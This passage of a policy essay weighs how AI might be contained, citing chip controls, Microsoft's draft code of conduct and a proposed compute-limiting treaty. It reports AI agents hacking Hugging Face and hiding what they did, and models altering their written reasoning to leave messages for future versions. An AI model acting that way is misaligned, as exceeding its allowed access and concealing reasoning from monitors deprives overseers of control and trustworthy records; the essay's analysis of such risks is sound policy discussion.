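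These controls were meant to slow a rival, not to contain AI. They may help the United States keep its lead, but they don't restrict what American companies build, and they cannot recall an open-weight model. Advanced chips are more like the supercomputers of the 1990s than like plutonium, because controlling them strongly limits the training of the best models but only weakly limits research, and hardly limits the running of models that are already public.

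### Companies in the lead

Private companies usually develop new technologies, as they did with leaded petrol, CFCs and most encryption products. The wartime bomb programme was the exception. AI follows the usual pattern, and almost all the recent models that Epoch compares come from companies. Zaidi and Dafoe put private developers first in their list and expect companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

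Companies can be easier to control than states, because they have offices, bank accounts and lawyers, and a court can fine them. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs that no court could have imposed on the Soviet Union. The leading AI companies are difficult to control today because governments see them as a source of national power and so have a reason to be lenient. This is not wholly new, since German chemical companies supplied poison gas in the First World War. In November 2025 Microsoft AI published Suleyman's view that developers also face a collective action problem, because those who build less safe systems may be able to move faster. Butler and Allan Dafoe described the same kind of competition, Butler in the spread of machines and Dafoe among military rivals.

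### When the equipment can work around the controls

Autonomy seemed the most likely of Suleyman's four features to be new in kind, but it has precedents. A naval mine needs nobody to fire it, and in 1988 a self-copying program by Robert Morris, an American graduate student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Bacteria even evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them.

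But an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may find another route when a safeguard blocks the first. A mine does not respond to attempts to clear it, Morris's program could do only what he had written, and bacteria adapt blindly, over many generations. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software, and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

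OpenAI later disclosed another problem, involving the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act. People can read this text to check what a model is doing. In an interview reported in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, Suleyman, who runs a competing laboratory, said OpenAI had found models altering the text to leave messages for future versions of themselves. He said nobody knew why.

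Such incidents challenge an assumption that earlier systems of control could make, that only people cheat. A government might hide plutonium from an inspector, but the plutonium itself did nothing to avoid discovery. A sceptic could treat the incidents as ordinary failures of computer security, because the people who built the agents, gave them tools and started them remain responsible. But if software can get around a safeguard that its own operators want to work, controlling the operators is no longer enough. Norbert Wiener anticipated part of this problem in 1960, so the idea isn't new, but the practical difficulty is new in kind and the evidence for it is recent.

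### Systems that help build their successors

The idea of machines producing better machines is also old. Butler discussed machine reproduction in the nineteenth century, and in 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" if a machine could design machines better than itself. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (September 2026) reported a warning similar to Butler's ideas.

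Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people still did the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that some large technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial part of their code. Scher writes that the leading AI companies are now trying to automate their own engineering and research. He says people are still important to this work, but he expects AI's share of it to grow substantially within several years.

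These claims warrant caution because companies that sell AI have an interest in describing it as capable. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the research, since people may still choose the questions, design the experiments and judge the results.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the research would not show how much faster the research is going. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for large experiments to run, adding more researchers, human or AI, will not help much. Scher notes that there is no public agreement on how much a shortage of computing power holds back AI research.

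Automating research would make containment harder mainly by removing a control that has depended on people. Paul Berg's pause worked because the scientists in every laboratory that could do the experiments were willing to wait. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the AI frontier, few enough for a government to identify. It could interview them, protect those who report violations, or make the work a crime. An AI system that does research would be much easier to copy and hide than a person, though governments could monitor it with fewer legal and ethical objections.

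So far, the companies claim that researchers have a much better tool, which is a difference of degree. It would be a difference of kind if the systems could continue the research after people had stopped.

### Warnings without a Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments may have to decide about later technologies before these cause a visible disaster like Hiroshima. That is a real obstacle, but regulators have usually faced it. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol without a disaster on that scale, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone could name a person killed by ozone loss. A visible disaster doesn't guarantee an agreement either, since Hiroshima did not produce one.

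The Hugging Face incident shows how differently people can respond to a lesser warning. The Indian Express reported that Suleyman called it "a warning shot". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing faster than the measures to make it safe, and asked for stronger tests, independent evaluation, coordination among the leading companies and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI's systems that employees have. Financial Express reported that Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

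ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had described such concerns as "a hoax". By the end of September, however, his government had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and he had signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

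Berg's letter of 1974 is the nearest precedent for leading researchers asking their own field to slow down. His colleagues gave up a few months of work, while an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Amodei's first proposals would therefore do more to reveal what companies are building than to limit how fast they build it, though that could still help. In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman said that coordination would mean disclosing to third parties how capable each company's models are. An evaluator might check those capabilities without copying the model, which would ease the conflict between openness and security that arms inspectors faced.

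### Limiting the system, the spread or the damage

Since the book, Suleyman has used "containment" in a narrower sense. In a January 2026 post quoted in NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he defined it as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints. He distinguished this from alignment, which means giving a system values that make it act in people's interests. He argued that alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely". He also wants developers to build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, because he thinks these would be easier to contain than a general system with a lot of autonomy.

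Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, evade human oversight, or help with biological and chemical weapons. ITPro reports that the company plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. By Suleyman's definitions, these rules are mostly alignment. Training a model to accept being switched off is useful, but it does not ensure that people can switch the model off if the training fails. The code also has no effect on models that other companies publish, so it does not address the problem of spread, which occupied much of Suleyman's book.

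Others would limit AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, until someone can show how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

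The limit on chips applies the best idea of the Board of Consultants, since having too many in the wrong place would be a violation whatever the owner intended. It would not stop the half of research improvements that needed fewer than eight chips, so the treaty would also restrict some research. As training methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for banned training runs to get the same protection, whereas officials kept raising the threshold in the old supercomputer controls. Each reduction would forbid work that had been legal.

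Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their case rests on the view that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that the treaty would fail and leave cautious countries behind, could accept their analysis of chips and still reject the plan.

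Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a general approach. They argue that limits on who can build powerful AI will be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a given model falls. Such limits also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that misuse does less damage. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can stop the fraud when it arrives.

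This is persuasive for fraud and many kinds of hacking, where people can absorb individual failures and learn from them, but much less so for an engineered pandemic, where the first success might kill millions. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air would help against that too, but they take time to develop and install. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability therefore helps most when people use the time to prepare. On Epoch's figure, they would have about four months between when an ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. That may be enough to repair much vulnerable software, but in 2020 scientists and regulators needed almost eleven months to get from the published sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first vaccine authorized after large trials.
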